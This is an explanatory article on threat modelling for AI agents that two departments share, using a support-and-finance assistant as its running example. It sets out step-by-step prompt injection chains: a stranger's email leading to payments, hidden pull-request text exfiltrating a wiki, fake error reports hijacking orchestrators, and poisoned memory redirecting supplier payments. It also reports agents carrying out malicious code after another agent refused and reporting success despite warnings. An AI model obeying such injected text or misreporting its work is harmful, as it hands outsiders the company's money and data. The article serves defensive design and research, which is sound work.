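# Threat modelling for multi-agent systems that share an agent or a boundary

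## What does it mean for two subsystems to share an agent?

A shared agent is an AI agent that reads from or acts for two or more parts of an organisation that otherwise keep their data and powers separate. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads text, chooses an action and sees the result until it has done the task. Sharing one agent saves money and effort, but an outsider who gains influence over it from one side may be able to reach the other. Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system, where they could get in and what they could do once there. A security review that looks at each side separately can miss an attack that passes through the shared agent.

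### The basic terms

A language model by itself only produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies, describes an agentic system as a model combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment.

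A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, state or tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) starts from the premise that a system built from individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. One of its examples is an employee help desk that works across several teams of one company. The premise applies to shared agents because the harm an agent can do depends on who can write to it and what it can access, and testing the agent on its own leaves out both.

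A subsystem is a group of agents, tools and data with its own users and security rules. It works for principals, the people, organisations or programs on whose behalf it acts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and so as the unit of accountability. If two departments act through a single principal, the logs will record both under one name.

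Authority is what a component can do and has permission to do, including through the credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) it holds. The opening part of the 1975 paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives an airline example. A human reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservation agent, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both employees use the same computer system but have different authority, and the system has to enforce that difference.

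A trust boundary is a line between two sides that deserve different degrees of trust, so someone should check the data or requests that cross it. An email from a member of the public crosses one when it arrives. A system's attack surface is every place where an attacker can put something in or get something out, and each tool, data source or memory store adds to it.

A threat model sets out what needs protecting, what the attacker can do, and which components the defender relies on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, other companies and several American universities, gives a short one for agents. The attacker controls some of the web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent reads, but cannot access the model's internals. The defender does not assume that the model will resist manipulation, and relies on the components around it to allow or block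 each action. For a shared agent, a natural extra condition is that the attacker can write to an input of one subsystem but has no account on the other.

The attacker's usual technique is prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, so the attacker never needs to log in. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

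### One assistant for support and finance

Suppose a company gives its support desk and finance team the same assistant. The support desk answers customer emails, and in practice anyone can email it. The finance team keeps the payment records and pays people. For support, the assistant reads incoming mail, drafts replies and checks whether refunds have gone through. For finance, it answers questions about past payments and issues new ones.

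Each of these uses is reasonable by itself, and support staff do need to know about refunds. But before the assistant, a support worker who received a stranger's email had to ask a colleague in finance for anything involving money, and that colleague could refuse. With the assistant, the same component reads the email and can make payments. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes the general condition, in which agents chain actions across systems while no single human approves each step.

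The inbox is a source, meaning an input that an outsider can write to. The payment tool is a sink, an action or disclosure that can cause harm. The assistant is a seam, a component that two subsystems share and through which data or authority can pass from one to the other.

The running example is invented, but it resembles what security agencies worry about and what vendors sell. In one hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only at deployment. In another, an attacker compromises an agent that triages support tickets and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that whole teams share. One monitors support channels and public forums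 and turns complaints into tickets, and another prepares journal entries and reconciliations for the accounting team. OpenAI presents these as separate agents, and merging them would give a company roughly the assistant in the running example.

### What exactly the two sides share

The **context** is the text the model processes at once: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents and tool results. When the assistant opens a customer's complaint and then looks up the refund, the complaint and the payment record are both in the context, and either can affect what the assistant does next.

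*Harness-MU* (2026) formalizes the situation as a single agent serving users u₁ to u_N. Each user u_k has a private context C_k, which holds that user's credentials and restricted records, and the agent works from a view of the context that depends on the user. A permission function Auth takes a user and a piece of the system's state and returns 1 if the policy allows access and 0 otherwise. In the running example, Auth(finance, supplier bank details) = 1 and Auth(support, supplier bank details) = 0. The function is easy to write down but hard to apply at the right time. If the bank details are already in the context when the assistant drafts a reply for support, the check comes too late to keep them out.

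The model itself may not reliably keep track of who is allowed to see what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models on this kind of task and found that they did not keep stable priorities when users' objectives conflicted, and that privacy violations increased over repeated interactions. The study used synthetic scenarios and simulated users, so it is hard to say how large the problem would be in a real office.

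**Credentials.** The assistant pays people by presenting a token to the payment system. If it uses one token for all its work, the payment system cannot distinguish a request that began with the finance director from one that began with a customer's email. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run themselves and reach through chat apps. The *Security trust model* in its documentation states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools. For this purpose, an email that the assistant reads counts as a message to it.

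Commercial products do not always separate credentials by user. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent running in ChatGPT can use the app connections of the person who asked, where the app supports it. In Slack, the same agent generally uses connections that belong to the agent or that its builder configured, because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person. The agent's authority may therefore depend on who is asking in ChatGPT but not in Slack. The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to make every agent a distinct principal with its own keys, which helps to tell agents apart but does not distinguish between two departments that share an agent.

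**Memory** is what the agent stores during one task and reads back in a later one. For example, the assistant might save a note in March while handling a customer's email, then retrieve it in April when the finance team asks about that customer and nobody remembers where the note came from. OpenAI limits memory to the individual user for runs in ChatGPT and to the channel for runs in Slack, and keeps the two separate. This restricts sharing, but if both departments use the same Slack channel, they would still have a memory in common.

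A **bridge** is software that carries messages, state or requests between two protocols or networks, and a **gateway** is a common point through which users and agents connect. Suppose the company gives support and finance separate assistants and routes both through one gateway to the mail server and the payment system. There are now two agents, but they still share a boundary at the gateway.

How much two subsystems share through a gateway depends on its settings. In OpenClaw, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can by default list, read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The session key only selects where a message goes and does not authorize access. The developers do not consider this a flaw. They support one trust boundary per gateway and tell anyone whose users do not trust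 each other to run separate gateways. A company therefore cannot determine what its departments share by counting agents alone, because departments with separate agents may still have access to each other's sessions through a shared gateway.

### Least common mechanism

The worry about shared components is much older than language models. One of the eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection* is least common mechanism, which means minimising the amount of mechanism that more than one user shares and all of them depend on.

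One argument for it is that any shared mechanism, especially one that involves shared variables, can leak information between its users. When one program writes a value and another reads it, information passes between them whether or not the designer intended it. The assistant's context and memory are unusually large shared variables in this sense.

A shared mechanism also has to meet the standards of everyone it serves, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or a few. The support desk might be happy with an assistant that occasionally misreads an email, since the result is an awkward reply, but for the finance team the result is money sent to the wrong person. If they share the assistant, it has to meet finance's standard in all its work, including the support work, where it reads whatever strangers send.

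Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the principle with two ways of adding a function to a computer. It can be a supervisor procedure, which is part of the privileged core that all users share, or a library procedure, which each user runs as though it were their own. They recommend the library procedure because a user who distrusts it can replace it or not use it, and so avoid being harmed by a mistake in it.

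This advice confuses people because a library also looks like something shared. In a comment on Shostack + Friends' 2005 blog post *Star Wars and Least Common Mechanism*, a reader called Nikita pointed out that a library lacks the shared data and resources through which information could flow.

The distinction also applies well to language models. If support and finance use the same model in separate deployments, with separate contexts, credentials and memories, they are much like two users of a library procedure. They share the model's weaknesses, so an injection that works on one deployment will probably work on the other, but a customer's email to support can't reach the finance team's tools. A single running assistant serving both teams is more like the supervisor procedure.

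The principle is to minimise common mechanism, which is weaker than abolishing it. Saltzer and Schroeder use a separate term, complete isolation, for compartments between which no information or control can flow. Complete isolation would not work for the company, because its support staff need to know whether a refund went through. But the company can ask how little has to pass between the departments for them to find out.

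### Why a model is a harder thing to share than code

The shared procedures of 1975 were programs that took data from a caller and carried out steps their programmers had fixed beforehand. Malicious data could do damage only by triggering a bug, because the procedure otherwise did not treat data as instructions. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

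A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The company's instructions, the employee's question and the customer's email all become one stream of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no distinction within that stream and only predicts the next token.

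In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the submitted value as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent protection for the inside of a model. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past them. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with legitimate authority that other people may always be able to misdirect.

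*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that an old problem is returning with LLM agents. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which the paper counts among the root causes of software vulnerabilities. It concludes that agent designers should go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. That seems right, but the principle of least common mechanism needs a stronger reading when the mechanism is a model. In the 1975 version, a shared mechanism is a potential path for information. In a shared agent, anything that can carry information into the context can also carry instructions, so a customer's email may change what the assistant does with the finance team's tools, even if no programmer made a mistake. A shared agent is also harder to certify, because nobody can read through a model's weights line by line and assure the finance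 team that it will behave.

### Why organisations share agents anyway

The obvious reason to share an agent between subsystems is to save computation and time. Microsoft's planning guide for companies, *Single agent or multiple agents*, notes that separate agents repeatedly process much of the same context and that each handoff between them adds delay. It also argues against splitting on security grounds, because more agents mean more credentials to manage and more points at which data is in transit.

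Teams also share agents because some work spans more than one team. A question about a late refund belongs partly to support and partly to finance, and an assistant that sees only half of it gives a poor answer. OpenAI promotes its workspace agents on this basis, saying that many important workflows depend on shared context and handoffs between teams. It also promotes them as convenient, since a team can build an agent once and correct it in conversation, and the agent's memory makes it more useful over time. The features that make sharing attractive are largely the ones that create the seam.

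The best security argument for sharing an agent is that the company can apply checks in one place. In OpenAI's product, administrators decide which apps and actions agents may use, actions that change data require human approval by default, and the logs cover calls to connected apps as well as reads and writes of memory. Reviewing one configuration is easier than reviewing six. But a company can share the checks without sharing the model. A small checkpoint made of ordinary code is also a common mechanism, but people can inspect it, and both departments might come to accept it.

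Microsoft recommends using several agents from the start when a task crosses security or compliance boundaries, partly because a single agent needs permission for every action it might have to take. By that criterion, support and finance should not share an assistant, but they could easily end up sharing one. A company might start with an assistant that drafts replies to customers, connect it to the payment records a few months later so that it can answer questions about refunds, and later still let it issue small refunds. The public inbox would then be connected to the company's bank account without anyone having decided that it should be.

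## How does compromise cross an agent that serves both sides?

In the running example, an attack on the finance team starts with an email to the support desk. The attacker has no account at the company and never contacts anyone in finance.

1. The attacker writes to support about a late refund. Part of the message addresses the assistant rather than the staff.
2. A support worker asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and draft replies. The assistant opens the email, and the attacker's text enters its context.
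3. Because the email mentions a refund, the assistant looks up the customer in the payment records, which is why the company connected it to them. The context now holds the attacker's text and finance's data together.
4. The model chooses its next action on the basis of everything in the context. If the attacker's text prevails, that action could be a payment to the attacker, or a reply containing someone else's bank details.
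5. The software around the model sends the payment request with the company's token. The payment system checks the token, finds it valid and pays.

Apart from the model's choice in step 4, every component worked as its makers intended, and nobody stole a password or exploited a bug. A model may well ignore the attacker's text, but the attacker can send as many emails as they like.

### Mixed context and pooled authority

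Two conditions made this attack possible. A **mixed context** combines text that outsiders can write on one side with data or tasks from the other. **Pooled authority** means an agent can use both sides' credentials in the same run, whoever started it. The two often occur together, but a company can have one without the other.

Suppose the company has only the mixed context. The assistant can read payment records while working for support, but the payment system rejects any payment request from a support run. The attacker can no longer get paid. However, the records are still in the context and the assistant can still use support's permission to email customers, so the attacker may receive a reply containing another customer's details. A support worker who reads each draft might notice, but she will probably be checking the tone and the facts of the complaint.

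Pooling authority without also mixing context is harder to maintain. Suppose the assistant starts each task with an empty context and loads only one side's material, but uses one token for everything. During a support task, the attacker's text can include a request to fetch the payment records, which the token permits. If the assistant complies, its context then contains material from both sides. Separate contexts, which a later section examines as a remedy, protect finance only if the runs that read strangers' mail also lack finance's credentials.

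An agent that holds both sides' authority exposes each side to the other's employees, even if no outsider's text ever reaches it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, found over six months. Multiple agents held the credentials of individual users and were open to any authorized user of the internal network. The testers often told such an agent that they were debugging it or were administrators, and it regularly did what they asked. In many cases they could also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had this fault, so the post is good evidence that companies make this mistake, but not of how often they make it.

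### The compiler with two masters

Security engineers call a component in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which Hardy describes as a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that let them name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, where the statistics file was. That directory also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

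The compiler could write to the billing file, but only as a side effect of the permission it needed for the statistics. Hardy concludes that the fundamental problem was authority from two sources. The compiler had both the user's authority and its own, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

He also asks when the program became wrong. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the company granted the extra permission. To discover this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The assistant in the running example could go wrong in the same way, since the people who add the payment tool have no particular reason to recheck how it drafts replies.

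To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing explicitly between its own authority and the user's. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some needed authority over things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorize its use. With capabilities, a user who wanted output in a file would have to pass the compiler the right to write to it, which the user could do only if they already held that right.

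Switching hats, or choosing which authority to act under, would work less well for an agent than for a compiler. A programmer could decide in advance that the compiler writes statistics under one authority and debugging output under the other. If an agent's model chooses the authority, it does so after reading the attacker's email, which can influence that choice as it can any other.

### Who lacks the permission?

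Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the confused deputy a formal definition. They start from a set of permissions R, in which a pair (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. An agent is a confused deputy when its action accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. Their example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does, and it runs the query. In the running example, the user could be a support worker and the resource the suppliers' bank details.

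The definition suggests limiting the agent to what its current user could do. NVIDIA recommends this, and it would have stopped much of what the red team did. But it doesn't help when the user has permission to do what the attacker wants. Suppose the finance director asks the assistant to read a customer's complaint and say whether the company owes a refund. The director may pay anyone, so (director, payments) ∈ R. If the complaint causes the assistant to make a payment, the check passes because the director's permissions cover it.

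Siu and colleagues classify that case as indirect prompt injection. Their framework requires both that an input that led to the action came from an unauthenticated source and that the action does not serve the user's task. They require both because people often want outside text to influence an agent. For example, someone who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to use the oven temperature given there, even though the website is an unauthenticated source.

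Some requests serve the task but could also come from an attacker. A customer might ask for their refund to go to a new bank account because they have closed the old one, and a thief could make the same request. Siu and colleagues give a similar example in which text in a recipe tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the task. Yet their combined definition of a secure action allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. It could catch the example only through a separate condition on where data may flow.

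The definitions are also hard to apply in practice, because a defender must know which input caused an action and whether that action serves the task. The framework assigns these judgements to "oracle functions", which specify the information a defender would need but which real systems can only approximate. The framework is therefore useful for deciding what went wrong in a given case, but it is not a defence that a company can deploy.

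### Crossings through a user who has access

An attack disclosed in July 2026 depended on a user with legitimate access. Companies use Microsoft's Azure DevOps to store code and manage projects. Microsoft publishes a server that connects agents to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) reports how the firm Manifold Security used the server to cross from one project into another.

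The attacker could propose code changes in one project and had no access to the other. They proposed an ordinary-looking change whose description included text that the web page does not display but the server passes to agents. A reviewer then asked their agent to review the change. The agent triggered an automated job in the other project, read a confidential wiki page, and posted the page as a comment on the change, where the attacker could read it. The agent made every call with the reviewer's credentials, and the reviewer had permission for each one.

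Manifold got the same result with two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, so the fault is not specific to one product. The attack needs a reviewer with wider access than the attacker, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior. It also needs an agent that can run tools without asking for approval. Manifold tested only with approval prompts turned off, and a reviewer who had to approve a job in an unrelated project might have refused.

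Microsoft had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text as data. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs but not to the descriptions of proposed changes. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the problem, and The Hacker News found that the gap was still in the source code on 21 July. The reviewer's broad access and the lack of approval prompts seem to matter more, since spotlighting makes injection harder but doesn't prevent it.

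*IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025), from the security vendor Lasso, describes a scenario even closer to the running example. The title refers to the merging of a person's separate accounts into one operational identity inside an agent. In the scenario, a stranger fills in a company's contact form, which creates a support ticket. Lea, who handles customer tickets, asks her assistant to process the latest ones. The assistant reads the stranger's instructions, collects internal documents from Notion and conversations from Slack, and puts them in a new GitHub issue. Each service accepts the request because it comes from Lea's account.

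This finding deserves some caution because Lasso sells protection for AI systems, and the post gives no success rates and doesn't say how many attempts it took. The finding is believable, though, because the mechanism is the same as in the Azure DevOps case. One of the post's recommendations is to give each agent a single, narrow identity, but Lanyado and colleagues concede that this would not always help, citing Lea's case. They don't explain why, but presumably Lea needs all of those accounts for her job, so an agent that works as Lea would still have them.

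### When the other side is another agent

A company could give finance its own agent and let other agents send it requests. Many multi-agent systems use an **orchestrator**, an agent that divides a task into parts and assigns them to specialised agents. The finance agent then never reads the support inbox, but content from the inbox may still reach it through other agents' requests.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace how an injection can get through anyway. Their path has six steps:

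1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, a task that needs only reading.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for something more, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance agent and leaves out the fact that the user authorized only reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the payment.
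6. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot determine that a stranger's message led to the call.

This is a worked example in a literature review, and nobody measured how often it happens. It shows that the protection is lost when the orchestrator hands the task to the finance agent. An orchestrator usually summarizes when it delegates. If it writes "pay this invoice", the finance agent receives a request from the orchestrator with no sign of the stranger. Surapani and colleagues observe that the final action is then authenticated but no longer tied to what the user authorized.

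Ordinary credentials do not supply the missing information. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf in another, expresses permissions as scopes, such as permission to send email. Such a scope does not record which task the permission was for or who may receive the email. The payment service can check only the credential, which is genuine, so it accepts the request.

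The finance agent, by contrast, is a language model and could in principle find a request suspicious. But its instructions usually tell it to do what the orchestrator asks, and nearly everything the orchestrator asks is legitimate. An agent that questioned every request would be little use. An attacker can exploit this cooperation if their text reaches the finance agent as a message from another agent. Two studies from 2025 tested how agents behave in such arrangements.

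Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A user asked the system to open a web page or a file. The content imitated an error report and led the system towards running a malicious program. The agent that read it reported the supposed error to the orchestrator, which then called an agent that could run code. The attack thus took over the system's control flow, the sequence in which the orchestrator calls its agents.

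The study used four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ran every variant of the attack ten times. Averaged across models, the systems ran the malicious code in 45% to 64% of trials in the main web-page test, depending on the orchestrator. Rates for individual combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini with one AutoGen orchestrator. Older prompt-injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

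Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from indirect prompt injection. The distinction seems a little too sharp, since a false error report on a web page also fits the usual definition of an indirect injection. The comparison does show that text resembling the system's own status messages worked where more familiar injections failed. Orchestrators use such messages to decide what to do next, so they can't simply ignore them.

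A refusal by one agent did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead, with a comment that nobody should execute it. The agent that ran code then executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

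*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of getting an agent to install malware on the machine that hosts it. Of the 18 models tested, all current in July 2025, 17 installed the malware when the instruction came in the user's own message, and 15 did so when it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. All 18 installed it when one agent read the document and passed the instruction to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the three models that resisted the instruction in the document but complied when it came from another agent.

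Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded (six wordings, three runs each), so all 18 models could count as vulnerable even if some complied far more often than others. The receiving agent's only job was to execute what the calling agent sent, so it may have obeyed as much because of that role as because of who sent the request. This distinction may not matter much to a company, because a finance agent that executes an orchestrator's requests has a similar role.

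Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages are better read as results for those older models than as estimates for current systems. Manifold's attack shows that an outsider's text could still steer widely used coding agents in mid-2026, but it provides no success rate and doesn't involve one agent passing requests to another.

### Leaks despite access control

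*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the company has set up its database permissions correctly, a case neither of the other two studies covered. It uses a small HR system with three agents. An orchestrator took questions from employees, one agent queried the database, and one sent email. The database had a public table and a private table containing social security numbers. If the person asking was not allowed to see the private table, the database agent could not access it or learn that it existed.

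The attacker lacked that privilege but could write to a text field in the public table. The paper suggests that the attacker could be a junior employee, or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically. The attacker then waited for a privileged employee to ask something harmless, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the attacker's text while looking up the answer, and this time it had access to the private table. If the attack worked, the agent fetched the numbers and asked the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

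The access control worked in the ordinary sense, denying every request from the attacker and allowing those from the privileged employee. The attack still succeeded because one agent's context combined the employee's privilege with the attacker's text, as in the finance director's case.

The study tested five models from 2025. It tested each model on every combination of ten attacks, two versions of each attack, five harmless questions and three database sizes. It ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. It counted a leak only when the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of questions per leak, as a range across the three database sizes.

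| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

Hiding the database's structure helped somewhat, but for three of the models it only delayed the attacker. Naik and colleagues point out that even one leak in 500 questions could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days. That seems to assume that every employee asks one question a day, has access to the private table and retrieves the attacker's text each time. A real company's data would probably take longer to leak, though a patient attacker could plant the text in many records.

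Claude Sonnet 4's result was no longer clean when the attacker's goal changed. In a version of the test without the email agent, the attacker's text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table. With an orchestrator in place, and an attacker who did not know the database's structure, Sonnet 4 leaked about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Its training may have taught it to be wary of suspicious email addresses, but the study offers this only as a hypothesis. In the running example, an assistant that would never email payment records to a stranger might still paste them into a support ticket that the stranger can read.

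A system with Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents below it leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions, roughly as often as when GPT-4.1 mini filled every role. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction when reporting its results, which obscured the instruction's intent. Sonnet 4 had resisted the emailed attacks when it filled every role, but here it received nothing obviously malicious. A company that uses its best model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones to read the mail may therefore get little protection from the better model.

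## What carries over through shared memory?

Memory lets one department's input affect another department's work long after the input is gone. In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker's text and the other side's data or authority had to be present in the same run. If the agent keeps notes, text that arrives in one run can do damage in a later run for a different person.

An agent's memory works in four steps. The agent writes a record after a task, and the system stores it, often after condensing it or merging it with older records. A later task retrieves the records that look relevant, and the model reuses them as part of its context. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe this with three functions. Suppose user u makes a request x and the agent responds with an answer y and actions a. The write function W then updates the shared state S:

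S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a).

When another user v later makes a request x_v, the read function R selects z = R(S′, v, x_v), and the agent's response is f(v, x_v, z). These equations apply whether or not u and v work in the same department. Many systems retrieve records by similarity of meaning, so they tend to retrieve a note about a customer when anyone asks about that customer.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains why persistent memory undermines the usual safety argument. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, a reviewer only has to check that its current input is clean and its tool calls are authorized. If it remembers, those checks are not enough, because filtering the current input does not remove anything harmful the agent saved earlier.

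### A crossing that takes a month

In the running example, a delayed attack could go as follows.

1. In March, a stranger writes to the support desk in the name of one of the company's suppliers, and mentions that the supplier has changed banks.
2. A support worker asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail and save anything useful. The assistant saves a note with the supplier's "new" account number, but not who supplied it.
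3. The support worker closes the ticket, and the company later deletes the email.
4. In April, someone in finance asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The assistant searches its memory for the supplier and finds the note.
5. The assistant pays the account in the note. The payment system accepts the request, because the finance worker has permission to pay suppliers.

The email is never in the context in April, so a filter that looks for hostile text has nothing to find. Starting each task with an empty context doesn't help either, because retrieval puts the note back in.

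Much of the damage happens in the second step, when an agent condenses what it has read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this step. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. A summary can drop the suspicious wording and the outside source but keep the part that triggers an action, so the agent later reads it as the user's own history or as something the user has already confirmed. Condensing can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

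The attack can fail at several points, since the assistant might not save the note, retrieve it or act on it. Its overall chance of success is therefore

P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved),

and a published success rate may cover only the last factor. One attack in the survey by Lin and colleagues succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the planted record, but only 35.6% of the time overall.

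### Contamination without an attacker

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a finance analyst asks for last month's refunds and tells the assistant to leave out any still awaiting approval. This makes sense for the analyst's report. But if the assistant saves the method and reuses it when a support worker asks how many customers are owed a refund, the answer will be too low.

Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination and distinguish three types. In semantic contamination, the agent adopts one user's reading of an ambiguous term, such as taking "last year" to mean the past twelve months. In transformation contamination, it adopts a way of processing data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers. In procedural contamination, it adopts a whole workflow, such as counting each patient once when the question was about total visits.

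To measure this, the researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the user who introduced them but wrong for someone else. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject that the agent could do correctly without the convention in memory. They ran each task with and without the earlier interaction in the shared state, three times per pair, and counted how often the interaction changed the outcome.

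The study tested two agents with different kinds of memory. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU) and keeps past questions and solutions as examples to reuse. The other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see the whole history of conversations with every user. The study also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove anything that applied only to that user. The table gives contamination rates before and after this cleaning.

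| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (stored solutions) | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU (stored solutions) | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack (stored conversation) | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well on conversation because the convention existed only in the words. In EHRAgent, the cleaner removed the sentence that described the convention but left the code that carried it out, which the agent then copied. A better cleaner could perhaps find and remove a rounding rule, which sits in a single function call, but a procedural convention shapes the order of the steps and the program's structure, so there is no single line to delete. Yang and colleagues suggest writing fresh code from a cleaned description of the task instead of reusing old code, which seems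 safer for spreadsheets and saved queries too.

Users may not notice the errors. On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal, and the agent returned no answer in the other 2%. On MIMIC-III, where the queries are more complicated and altered code is more likely to crash, the agent returned no answer in 41% of failures.

The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and matched them with tasks where they might, so these rates measure how often errors occur once such a pair arises, not how often a company's own assistant will go wrong. All the tests also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The study still shows that one user's honest instructions can spoil another user's work through shared memory, and a defence that looks only for malicious text would miss them.

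### Private facts in a common store

A shared memory can also leak information between users. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measured accidental leaks between colleagues who use the same agentic system. Its benchmark has 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as assigning work or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Each fact has two labels, one for whether the task needs it and one for which users may know it. For example, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

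A fact may be necessary for the task and still reach a colleague who has no right to it, which the benchmark counts as a visibility violation. If one agent serves everybody, as in the running example, the benchmark sets the violation rate at 100% by definition, because the agent's context holds everyone's facts.

The memory comparison therefore used systems with a separate agent for each user. In the version below, a coordinator passed messages between the agents. The agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with a strong instruction to protect privacy. "Both" means that each agent had a private store and could also use a common one.

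| Memory | Hidden facts exposed to the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 12.7 |
| Private | 10.1% | 54.3% | 12.3 |
| Both | 36.5% | 65.5% | 6.1 |
| Shared | 34.8% | 66.4% | 5.7 |

The shared store roughly tripled exposure. It also helped with the work, since agents could look facts up instead of asking for them. They sent fewer messages as a result, so fewer leaks occurred in messages. Someone who audited only the messages would conclude that the shared memory had improved privacy.

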